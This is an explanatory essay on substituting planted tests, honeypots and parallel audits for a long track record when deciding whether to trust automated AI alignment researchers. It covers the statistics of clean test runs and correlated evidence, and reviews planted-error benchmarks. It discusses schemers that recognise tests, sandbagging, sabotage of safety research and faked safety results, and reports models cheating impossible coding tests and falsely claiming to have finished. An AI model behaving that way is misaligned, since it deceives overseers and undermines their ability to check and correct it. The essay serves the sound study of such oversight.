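# Planted tests, honeypots and parallel audits as a substitute for a long track record in AI researchers

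## How a track record builds trust in AI researchers, and why it takes time

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. People still direct most of it, but AI companies have begun to give parts of it to AI systems. An automated alignment researcher is an AI system that does this research with little or no human help. It might design an experiment on another model, write the code, interpret the results and recommend a change in how the company trains its next model. Someone then has to decide whether to act on the recommendation.

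When the researcher is a person, that decision depends heavily on her track record, meaning how her past work has turned out in real use. Colleagues know which of her earlier results held up. A newly trained model has no such history. Its developer can give it real work and wait to see how it does. Observations from this work, where the consequences are real, are called deployment evidence. Alternatively, a tester can plant a fact, such as an error in a proof, or withhold one, such as the answer to a solved problem, and then grade the model's result with certainty. This fact is called the planted ground truth, and the results of such tests are called constructed evidence. The proposal is to run many of these tests at once to replace much of the waiting.

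### How far developers already rely on AI researchers

People can rely on AI researchers to different degrees. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt uses "deference" for the far end, where AI systems do virtually all the work of building better successors, manage outside risks and make the strategic decisions, and people no longer have safeguards that would hold if the systems turned against them. A developer can also defer on one kind of task and keep checking another, which Greenblatt expects to matter well before full deference. A nearer milestone is the "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AI labour that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith adapts the term from the researcher Jan Leike in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. Such labour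 may still depend on human supervisors, and Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in the safety or quality of the work.

A company can drift from supervising AI researchers to handing the work over to them without deciding to. Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher who calls this handover "passing the buck", imagines agents that finish 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day. A person still approves deployments, but nobody can read that much work, so the person would not know if the agents faked their safety results.

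AI systems in late 2026 are some way short of this, but it is hard to say how far, because the figures depend on what developers choose to disclose. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported Anthropic's own measure in September. The 26 percent covers AI research and development in general, and the share for alignment research may be higher or lower. In November METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published a review based on internal data and staff interviews. Its main finding, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), is that Anthropic develops its systems about twice as fast as it did a year earlier.

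Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR put the speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times and attributed about 80 percent of it, also with much uncertainty, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Staff use the models mainly as assistants and seldom as replacements. METR's narrower estimate, 1.9 times with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, rests on Anthropic's own benchmark index, so outside review only partly solves the problem of self-reporting. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the gain, while the alignment work on which trust is hardest to establish is hard to check.

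### Four things a record is supposed to show

A long, clean record is persuasive because it seems to establish competence, honest effort, the absence of scheming, and stability all at once. An AI system can do well on one of these and fail on another.

Competence is the ability to do the research to the required standard, including noticing where one's own argument may be weak. Honest effort means that the system applies this ability to what its overseers actually want. Carlsmith describes two ways effort can go wrong without scheming. In sycophancy, a model produces work that plays to the reviewer's biases. In reward hacking, it cheats the grading, for instance by getting round the tests that check its code. Scheming is the covert, strategic pursuit of a hidden objective. A schemer may sabotage research or sandbag, which means deliberately performing below its ability.

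Stability means that all this persists over long projects and under conditions that nobody foresaw. Greenblatt envisions thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies running for months at perhaps fifty times human speed. He worries that they might drift in their aims, become deluded, or form echo chambers that stop them from changing their minds.

With human researchers, much of the evidence on these points comes from ordinary acquaintance. Carlsmith gives the example of an employer whose review of an employee's code may catch innocent mistakes but miss bugs hidden on purpose. This review is enough only if the employer also has grounds to think the employee is hiding nothing. Most employers have such grounds for most colleagues, but they are harder to get for a new AI system. A hundred sound results are therefore good evidence of an AI system's competence and weaker evidence of its effort.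 Alone, they provide hardly any evidence about whether it is scheming, because a schemer could have produced the same results while waiting for a better opportunity.

### Why the evidence arrives slowly

Errors in research surface late, and how late depends on the task. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, while a fuzzy task lacks them and experts may disagree about the result. Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. They can quickly judge work that aims to improve a number, such as a model's error in predicting text. In what he calls normal science, in which he includes experimental alignment work, further experiments tend to expose mistakes. People can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it. This research includes threat models, overall strategies and much of the work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to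 use). If a true answer exists, people learn it after they have had to decide. A bad idea about capabilities leads to a failed training run, but a flaw in a safety case may go unnoticed until the system does the harm that the case had ruled out, and there may be no second attempt.

Some tasks also take a long time, which faster AI systems can partly offset. Greenblatt suggests a trial one-fifth as long as the period for which the AI systems will later work on their own. If they will work for five months at fifty times human speed, they will do about 21 years of work. A one-month trial would let people observe about four years' worth, and they would have to extrapolate by a factor of five. Greenblatt is less concerned about the length than about the difficulty of review. In some domains, he fears, a project of several years is about as hard to check as to produce, so human reviewers would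 need many months or years to judge it. Faster AI systems do not shorten this review unless they also help people carry it out.

A track record must cover many tasks before it is likely to include a rare failure. If an AI system sabotages one task in a thousand, independently each time, the chance that *n* tasks include no sabotage is 0.999 to the power *n*. This chance is about 90 percent for 100 tasks and 37 percent for 1,000, and it falls below 5 percent only at about 3,000. The independence assumption is doubtful, since copies of one model may well fail together. Many copies can get through 3,000 tasks quickly, but the right occasions for sabotage can take a long time to arrive. A schemer that plans to act when it can shape its successor's training gets that chance perhaps once per model generation, and doing more routine bug fixes doesn't make it come sooner.

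How long an observer must wait to judge stability is open to dispute. Greenblatt guesses that most of the difficulty lies in getting AI systems to match top experts safely over any reasonable duration, such as a month, and that extending this to a decade's worth of work is easier. If he is right, an observer could learn a lot about a system's stability from a few months of close observation. His guess relies on the hope that the systems will extend their own reliability as they work.

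### The cost of waiting, and the problem of successor models

The case against waiting for a long track record is that AI capabilities keep advancing in the meantime. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, one in which AI labour speeds up the development of more capable AI, and one in which it speeds up the work of keeping such AI safe. If the first loop runs while safety research still depends on slow and scarce human labour, he expects the humans to run out of time, unless companies or governments hold capabilities back. Greenblatt would much rather have more time. He thinks deferring to AI in a rush carries huge risks, and he writes about it because there may be no better option. He thinks a few extra years would make the testing far easier, since it depends on human labour and judgement that AI cannot readily speed up.

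Waiting is also a problem because a track record belongs to a particular model, and developers replace models. If METR's estimate is roughly right, Anthropic now makes about as much progress in a year as it used to make in two. By the time a developer has spent a year learning that a model deserves trust, it could have little use for that model.

Some of the trust earned by one model should carry over to its successor. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it, and a developer's training methods are part of that process. Several honest models in a row from the same methods are a reason to expect another. But the new model is usually more capable, and often the methods have changed too. Greenblatt thinks that greater capability makes scheming more likely and, beyond some level, makes it harder to get an AI system to pursue people's interests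 on work they cannot check. He would therefore defer only to systems slightly above the minimum ability the job requires. In his view, a weaker model's record is a poor guide to whether its stronger successor schemes. Competence is less of a worry, because the developer can test the new model on the old tasks.

Another answer is to let a trusted model vouch for the next one. Greenblatt hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AI systems are aligned, wise and competent enough to build successors that are more so. Clymer similarly pictures agents noticing and repairing small faults in one another, like a ball that rolls back to the centre of a bowl after a small push. Errors might instead accumulate from one model to the next. Clymer says he does not know whether his picture holds in practice. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists but unsure how hard it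 is to reach.

Constructed tests have an advantage over a track record because a developer can run all of them on a new model as soon as training ends, while the model's deployment record starts at zero. The advantage shrinks if the tests have leaked into the training data, or if the developer has kept adjusting its methods until the model passed. For the second problem, Greenblatt suggests holding back another set of tests, different enough from the first to reveal the overfitting.

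### The proposal to compress the time

Much of the delay is a wait for occasions and for answers, and a tester can manufacture both. An error need not surface on its own if the tester planted it, and a result that people already know can stand in for one that the future would have supplied. Five families of test work in this way or support those that do:

- Research tasks with planted errors or withheld answers show whether an AI system finds a mistake that the tester inserted, or reaches a result that the tester knows and the system has not seen.
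- Sandwiching tests whether non-experts with an AI's help reach the answers of experts, whom the testers keep aside to grade them.
- In an auditing game one team trains a model with a hidden property, and another team, which does not know what the property is, tries to find it.
- A honeypot is a staged situation in which a model could misbehave and seems likely to get away with it.
- Internals-based checks read or alter a model's internal activations or weights instead of judging only its outputs.

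These tests cover different parts of the record. Planted errors and withheld answers mostly test competence, and honeypots mostly test for misconduct. An auditing game tests whether the auditors' methods would have found a hidden objective of a known kind, so it provides no direct evidence about the AI researcher that a company wants to trust. None of the five produces a long stretch of real work, and all the behavioural tests provide weaker evidence if the model can tell, or merely suspects, that someone is testing it.

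### Clymer, Carlsmith and Greenblatt on what to test

Clymer argues that passing the buck to AI agents improves safety if they are both more capable and more trustworthy than the people they replace. He expects capability to be fairly simple to establish and compares the process to hiring. Talking with the agents serves as the interview, and their everyday work inside the company serves as the work test. In place of a résumé, he proposes removing recent AI research from the training data, asking the agents to make progress in those areas, and seeing whether they reach the same results faster than people did. The expense would probably limit a developer to a few such trials.

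Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) also suggests holding out all data from after 2020. Testers would then check whether the agents forecast later events better than people can and whether they discover key results in major fields. They could also hold out the alignment research of 2020 to 2025 and measure how much of it the agents rediscover. Clymer is responding to an objection that he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth and sums up as "garbage-in, garbage-out". The objection is that people want AI help because they do not know how to make powerful AI safe, so a model trained on their judgements will repeat their errors in polished form.

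Clymer replies that graders don't need to know the right answer if they can recognise good ways of improving one's beliefs, such as responding sensibly to new evidence. They can practise on questions about which they have no strong opinions. A commenter on the essay objected that, to stop an AI from telling original research apart from work that humans know how to grade, developers would have to restrict its knowledge so severely that it might be useless for many kinds of research. Clymer concedes that the method fails if the agents are faking their good behaviour. Rediscovering known results is evidence of competence, and he leaves detecting fakery to a separate research programme.

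Carlsmith expects developers to be able to automate experimental alignment research about as well as research in physics or biology, because experiments provide feedback on the work. They could then use a great deal of that automated labour to improve the ways of checking conceptual research. For example, researchers could write subtly bad philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people spot flaws they missed on their own. They could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and ask physicists from other specialities to recover those results with the model's help. They could also train a model on problems of difficulty one and test whether its good behaviour extends to difficulty two, where people can still check it. The result would be evidence about how the model behaves on problems of difficulty three, which are too hard for people to check.

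A model that deliberately manages the impression it makes would make this last kind of inference unreliable. Carlsmith sets scheming aside for much of his argument, then returns to it as a reason to demand higher standards of evaluation. The concession matters most for conceptual work, where people have a poor record of agreeing on what is true.

Greenblatt makes the same separation and states it at the outset. He assumes that developers have dealt with scheming by other means, and likewise with poisoned training data, hostile users who hijack the system, and models that behave differently because they notice a test. What remains is to find out whether a well-meaning AI system is any good at work that people cannot check. He considers four sorts of behavioural test:

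- Analogous research in fields where people have more experience and can oversee the work better.
- Trial work in alignment itself.
- Narrow examinations of particular skills or judgements.
- Honeypots and similar traps, which he thinks suit the cruder forms of misconduct.

One of his suggestions avoids the need to filter training data. Organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have unpublished conceptual research, and testers could check whether an AI system reproduces or improves on it.

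Greenblatt expects such tests to give developers a usable signal for improving their systems, but not high levels of assurance. He also assumes from the start that the AI is not scheming, which is one of the four things a track record is supposed to show. He considers avoiding scheming a large part of what makes deference hard, so if nobody has solved that problem separately, passing his tests means much less.

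### Whether verification is the right condition at all

Clymer, Carlsmith and Greenblatt all assume that developers should gather evidence of good behaviour before they delegate. An opposing view holds that verified alignment is the wrong condition for delegation. Verifying that a model is aligned requires first specifying what counts as misalignment, and there is no independent standard to check that specification against. General principles never settle every case, so whoever applies them needs discretion. A developer who insists on full verification first would have to solve the alignment problem before automating any work on it.

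Supporters of this view draw an analogy with science, where researchers depend daily on results that they have not replicated and often could not. They manage because they trust one another within institutions that can find errors and hold people to account. Similarly, a developer could delegate to an AI system if it can handle cases that the rules leave open, does so stably and predictably, and people can identify its mistakes and correct the system.

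The argument is persuasive against anyone who demands proof of perfect alignment, though none of the three authors does. It is less clear that it spares a developer the need for evidence. A developer can learn only from tests or experience whether a system handles unforeseen cases predictably and whether its errors come to light. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested would fail the condition on correcting mistakes, because it would hide the errors that people need to find.

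## What a large number of parallel tests can establish

Suppose a developer gives a new AI researcher 3,000 tests in one day and it passes every one. The developer can then calculate an upper limit on how often the model fails. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that knowing the outcome of one doesn't help predict the outcome of another. Tests of a single model are rarely fully independent, and even slight dependence can eliminate most of the evidence they provide.

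### The rule of three

If the model has a chance *p* of failing any one test, its chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95 percent confidence solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 to find the failure rate at which the model would pass all *n* tests only 5 percent of the time. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so *p* is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

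After 300 tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1 percent, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1 percent. A single failure in n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n. The probability that the true rate lies below the bound also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand, so it need not be 95 percent.

Whether 0.1 percent is low enough depends on how much work the model will do. Clymer's imagined company runs 10,000 research tasks a day, so one failure in 1,000 would mean ten bad results daily, which could do a lot of damage if they were deliberate. The developer would need 30,000 tests without a failure to bring the bound down to one a day.

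Drug regulators apply the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such trials to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, and for how long. AI testers need the same advice because the formula accounts only for failures that a grader notices. If the grader misses half of them, 3,000 clean tests support an upper bound of 0.2 percent on the failure rate instead of 0.1 percent.

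### Exchanging days for copies

Suppose failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per copy per day. The chance of a clean record then depends only on the total number of copy-days. A thousand copies tested for one day have the same chance of showing no failure, e^(−1,000λ), as one copy watched for 1,000 days. A clean record in either case limits the rate to about 0.3 percent per copy-day. This equivalence is the statistical basis for replacing a long wait with many parallel tests. It holds only if the copies fail independently, the conditions stay the same over time, and the tests resemble the work the model will do.

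Results from a long track record and from parallel tests are not fully independent, because the same weights produce all of them. But a copy that works for 1,000 days keeps encountering new kinds of work, while 1,000 tests that one team writes in a week may all be similar. If none of those tests touches a particular weakness in the model, running them on more copies will not reveal it.

The need for unchanging conditions matters for stability, the part of a track record that concerns long projects. Suppose a model behaves well for the first 30 days of a project and then has a 1 percent chance of failing on each later day. A thousand copies tested for one day would all pass, while one copy watched for 1,000 days would almost certainly fail. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that when the failure rate varies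 with time, testers have to estimate it separately for each stage of operation, by putting the system into a state it might have reached by then. For an AI researcher, this could mean starting each copy with the files, notes and messages of a project already months old, though a model might notice that the history is fabricated.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a program's reliability can only be stated for a particular environment. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict how reliable it would be in another. Tests can predict reliability in use only if the test cases are a statistically representative sample of the inputs the program will receive. A developer can approximate such a sample for routine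 coding from logs of past work, but this is much harder for research that nobody has done yet.

Testers can stage rare occasions, while observers have to wait for them. Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to verify a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over ten hours, if each test took a tenth of a second. It would take 1.14 million years for a system that acts ten times a second, but only 16 days for one that acts once a month, because a system with few chances to fail can tolerate a higher failure rate on each. An AI system that gets to influence its successor's training once per model generation resembles the slow system, and a tester can stage that occasion thousands of times. Butler and Finelli caution that each test of a slow system usually takes longer, and that someone must also work out whether each answer was right, though planting the ground truth reduces that work.

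### What correlation costs

Correlation between tests reduces the amount of information they carry together. Let each of *n* test results have variance σ², and let every pair of results have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is then (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). The average of *m* independent tests has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of tests, meaning the number of independent tests that would be as informative:

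m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

| Tests run | Effective number, r = 0.001 | Effective number, r = 0.01 | Effective number, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 99 | 10.0 |
| No limit | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

With a correlation of 0.01, the first 100 tests are equivalent to about 50 independent ones, and the next 9,900 add only 49 more. If all 10,000 came back clean, applying the rule of three to 99 effective tests would give an upper bound of about 3 percent on the failure rate, compared with 0.03 percent if the tests were independent. Using the effective number of tests this way is only a rough approximation, because the formula for it describes the precision of an average, while the chance of a clean run depends on the whole pattern of dependence between the tests.

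When failures are rare, a correlation of 0.01 between test results is large. If a model fails one test in 1,000 and results have this correlation, a failure on one test raises the chance of failure on any other from 0.1 percent to about 1.1 percent. Copies of one model that share a misconception could easily produce results this correlated. Correlation would also reduce the value of running several audits of one model with similar tools.

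Testers also can't estimate *r* from clean results, because they can't see whether failures cluster until some occur. The estimate must come from weaker models that did fail or from an argument about how the tests are related.

### A schemer that recognises the tests

If a model can tell when it is being tested, its test results are correlated in a particularly damaging way, as a Bayesian calculation shows. Suppose that, before any testing, a model has a 10 percent chance of being a schemer. An aligned model never fails a test. A schemer has a 50 percent chance of being able to recognise every test, in which case it passes them all. Otherwise, it has a 5 percent chance of failing each test. The 50 percent figure is an assumption made for the calculation, not a measured recognition rate.

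The probability that a schemer passes 100 tests is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.503. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a model with 100 clean tests is scheming:

(0.1 × 0.503) / (0.1 × 0.503 + 0.9) ≈ 5.3 percent

The remaining chance of scheming is almost entirely the chance that the AI is a schemer that recognises tests, and further testing doesn't reduce it. Even after a million clean results, the chance of scheming stays at about 5.26 percent (0.05/0.95). If no schemer could recognise the tests, 100 clean results would bring the chance down to about 0.07 percent.

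The floor exists because a schemer is assumed to recognise either all the tests or none of them. If it instead had an independent one-half chance of recognising each test, it would fail 2.5 percent of tests on average, and 100 clean results would lower the chance of scheming to about 0.9 percent. More tests would lower it further. In the all-or-none case, a developer gains more from making the tests harder to recognise than from running more of them. Reducing the chance of recognition from one half to one tenth would lower the floor to about 1.1 percent.

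Adding a second family of tests, which the schemer had an independent one-half chance of recognising, would lower the floor to about 2.7 percent. The gain would be smaller if a schemer that could recognise one family could usually recognise the other.

The example makes the tester's job easier by assuming that an aligned model never fails, so a single failure proves scheming. A real AI researcher can also fail through incompetence or a misunderstanding, and the developer then has to work out why it failed.

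### Proving that failures are very rare

Engineers ran into these limits decades ago, when they began to put software in control of aircraft and nuclear plants. Butler and Finelli, both at NASA's Langley Research Center, consider a system that is allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure would be about ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and such systems were so expensive that testers could rarely run more than ten. AI developers can run far more. A million copies would cut the average wait to about fourteen months, but only if failures were independent to a degree that nobody could check.

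One proposed solution was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. Developers who use several AI systems to check one another's research rely on a similar idea. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million executions. If the failures are independent, two or more versions will fail together about three times in a trillion executions. A voting system that runs once a second would then have about a one in 100 million chance of failing in a given hour. Without independence, that chance could be anywhere between zero and about 1 percent.

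Experiments contradicted the assumption that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli describe a test in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. One version's failure is therefore a sign that the input is hard and that the next version may fail on it too. The same could be true of AI systems from different companies when they review a difficult argument.

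Even long testing may not expose a false assumption of independence. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so the versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours if their failures were independent. The true rate of joint failure is once in ten million hours, a thousand times higher. Testers could run the system for 100 years and would most likely see no joint failure, which they might take as confirmation that the versions were independent.

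In Littlewood and Strigini's Bayesian analysis, an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and sees it run for *t* hours without failure should give it an even chance of running another *t* hours without failure. If the requirement is a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, nearly all the observer's confidence that the program meets the requirement must come from what they believed before the test.

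Littlewood and Strigini apply similar reasoning to a development method that has succeeded every time so far. If nothing else is known about the method, the chance that it succeeds again after *n* successes is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a company's training methods had produced five trustworthy models in a row, the chance that the sixth would be trustworthy is 6/7, or about 86 percent. They consider even this probably optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones. In their view, combining a good record for the method with a clean test of the product helps, but not dramatically.

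Self-driving cars are a more recent case. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, starts from the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that American drivers caused in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that a fleet is no worse than human drivers, its developer would need 275 million miles without a death, which is the rule of three again. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars do have fatal crashes, estimating the rate to within 20 percent takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Showing a 20 percent improvement on human drivers, with an 80 percent chance of detecting it, takes more than 11 billion miles, or about 500 years.

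Less serious failures are much easier to measure because they happen more often. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, and the same fleet could show that its rate is no higher by driving 1.6 million miles without a crash, which would take about a month. The same is probably true of tests of an AI researcher. A few thousand tests can establish roughly how often it makes coding errors, but not that it would sabotage a safety result less than once in a million tasks.

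None of these authors concludes that testing is useless. Kalra and Paddock recommend adding simulation, tests of particular scenarios and pilot studies, and expect some uncertainty to remain when the cars go on sale. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing while noting that extremely high reliability is very hard to demonstrate that way.

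### Proxies and shared assumptions in safety research

All these calculations assume that a test measures what the developer cares about. A car crash is plainly a failure, but much alignment research has no such clear event to count. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that this could make automated research dangerously misleading even if the AI systems doing it are not scheming.

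In one proposed scenario, Agent N and its human colleagues study the next generation of AI agent, Agent N+1, and combine their findings into a safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the estimated probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. An overconfident assessment would therefore put an untrustworthy system to work assessing its successor.

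The estimate requires two judgements that people make badly and cannot easily check. One is how far a measurement bears on alignment. Nobody can safely give a possibly misaligned system the chance to do serious harm, so researchers measure proxies. They test honesty, look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, or try methods on weaker models that they have deliberately given a flaw. Someone must then decide what the results imply for a more capable system in real use.

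*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, an online essay, suggests that the outcome depends on whether researchers can find alignment tasks with feedback that is both fairly safe and fairly direct. Tests with planted ground truth are an attempt to supply such feedback. Their feedback is safe and their grading is certain, but researchers still have to judge how directly the results bear on later behaviour.

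Proxies can still support useful work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents, built with Claude Opus 4.8, that each try to train one fault out of a model, such as deception or sycophancy. The agents reliably improved scores on several safety benchmarks while largely preserving the model's general ability. Their best methods outperformed ideas from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because the people submitted a single idea while the agents could keep improving theirs against the benchmark. The study covers these faults partly because benchmarks for them exist. A higher score on a deception benchmark doesn't establish how the model behaves in situations outside the benchmark.

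The other judgement is how to combine many findings. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers by Agent N, each with evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. Scheming looks very unlikely if we treat the papers as independent. But all ten may assume that the "persona selection model" correctly explains how AI agents behave. If it doesn't, all ten can be misleading for the same reason, and scheming is much more likely than it seemed.

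Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose the prior chance of scheming is 10 percent, and an agent that is not scheming always produces favourable papers. If the shared assumption is true, a scheming agent produces a favourable result in each paper half the time. Ten independent favourable papers would then lower the chance of scheming to about 0.01 percent. Now suppose the assumption has a 20 percent chance of being false, in which case a schemer always produces favourable results. After ten favourable papers, the chance of scheming is about 2.2 percent, roughly 200 times higher, even though the papers contain no mistakes apart from the shared assumption. More papers of the same kind would hardly change it.

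Real dependencies can be harder to find than this one. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can be jointly dependent even when no two are correlated, which a single figure for *r* would not show. The pattern of dependence can also change abruptly. If Agent N+1 learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled out this ability would fail at the same time.

Human research has shared errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium for light, until experiment and a new theory led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when AI systems write the research. Copies of one model share weights and training data, and agents trained against one reward model inherit its biases. Human reviewers add their own biases, and the whole project may rest on one set of methods. AI systems can also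 produce so much research that an assessment draws on far more evidence, with more hidden connections in it.

The individual errors may also be harder to spot, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Later work might rest on arguments that people cannot follow. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own figures as evidence that faulty output is already common on hard tasks. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. They add that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

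Later work may not expose a bad assessment before the developer deploys a misaligned system. Carlsmith's greater confidence in experimental alignment research is partly compatible with this argument, since reviewers could judge each experiment correctly and still misjudge what a hundred of them imply together. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect stronger correlation in AI-written research but do not measure it. Their argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a total that assumes independence, but it does not establish how large the correction should be.

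### Reducing and modelling shared error

The most direct response is to make the tests differ. Suppose a developer replaces one family of 10,000 tests, with a correlation of 0.01 between them, with ten unrelated families of 1,000 tests each. The effective number of independent tests rises from 99 to about 910. If tests in different families still have a correlation of 0.001, it rises only to about 500. Real variety would require different authors, different graders and different theories of how a model might misbehave, since rewording a scenario leaves its assumptions in place. Such variety would probably help without making the tests fully independent. In the experiments with separately written software that Littlewood and Strigini surveyed, diversity improved reliability, but by much less than full independence would have.

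A developer can also try to represent the correlations explicitly. Bowkis and colleagues point to Bayesian belief networks, which safety engineers have proposed for this purpose. These are diagrams of claims and evidence in which each link carries a conditional probability. In the ten-paper example, the shared assumption would appear once, with links to all ten papers, and the calculation would give 2.2 percent instead of 0.01. But the network includes only the dependencies that someone has thought of, and people have to supply the probabilities. Butler and Finelli raised a similar objection to models of coincident software failure, which depend on quantities that no feasible amount of testing can measure.

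Another option is to rely on fewer pieces of evidence. An agent could pick out the most important papers, but the developer would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents might instead run a few new studies designed to capture the findings of a large body of research. A separate agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and its success would show how much of the original findings the new studies had preserved. People could then examine these few studies closely, although they could still contain an assumption shared by all the original research.

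Bowkis and colleagues also want to measure how well agents handle correlation by asking them to forecast sets of related events whose outcomes are known. To learn which errors get past review, they propose that one team have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them.

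## Research tasks with planted errors or withheld answers

Bowkis and colleagues propose hiding errors in papers for another team to find, which extends tests that researchers have run on AI reviewers since 2022. Tests with planted errors measure how well an AI system checks research, while tests with withheld answers measure how well it does research.

### How a planted-error test works

A tester starts with real work, such as a program, a dataset, a proof or a paper, and plants errors in a copy of it. She records each error, and ideally someone else confirms that it is one. The AI reviewer receives the copy without the record and writes a review. A grader then calculates the detection rate, which is the share of planted errors that the review describes. The reviewer should also receive an unaltered copy, so that the grader can count the complaints that turn out to be wrong. Otherwise, a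 reviewer could get a perfect detection rate by objecting to every line. Software testers have long planted faults in programs for similar reasons.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) tested whether a model's criticisms help people find flaws in summaries of short texts. Human writers made some of the summaries deliberately misleading and recorded the intended flaws. People who could read the model's criticisms found these flaws about 50 percent more often than people working alone. They also found about 50 percent more flaws in ordinary summaries, though nobody knew how many flaws those contained. The models may have had relevant knowledge that they left out of their criticisms. A detection rate measures only the flaws a reviewer reports, so a reviewer that keeps quiet about a flaw, as a model trained to sabotage research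 might, gets the same score as one that cannot see it.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to code. OpenAI's contractors put subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. ChatGPT, CriticGPT (a GPT-4 model trained to write critiques) and other contractors then reviewed the programs. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each program. Both models caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that the contractors wrote shorter reviews, and they are sure that some people could beat the models.

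The models also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques listed more real bugs but also more imaginary ones and more trivial complaints. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's draft caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false reports.

McAleese and colleagues also used programs with natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself. Human raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80 percent of the time for planted bugs, but only 63 percent for natural ones. The comparison is hard to interpret because the natural set contained only bugs that a person had already caught. The planted bugs were harder for people to spot and more severe on average, and most of CriticGPT's training data came from code with planted bugs.

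Neither set represents the most important errors, those that a model makes and nobody notices. CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in training data that human raters had marked as flawless, but nobody knows how many it missed.

### Planted flaws in scientific papers

More recent benchmarks plant errors in research papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, put 357 errors into 30 preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. The errors concern citations, numbers, mathematics or the general argument, and range from subtle to blatant. A subtle mathematical error might be a wrong sign on a minor term, while a blatant one might be a result with impossible units.

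They tested twelve reviewers, including their own system, Skepthical, which uses models from three companies, retrieves the cited papers, and checks equations and numbers with software. Skepthical and GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions had the highest totals. The table gives the percentage of planted errors that each found.

| Type of error | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, machine learning | GPT-5.5, machine learning |
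|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 46.7 | 18.2 | 53.3 | 57.8 |
| Numbers | 80.0 | 79.5 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| Mathematics | 73.8 | 75.6 | 77.8 | 91.1 |
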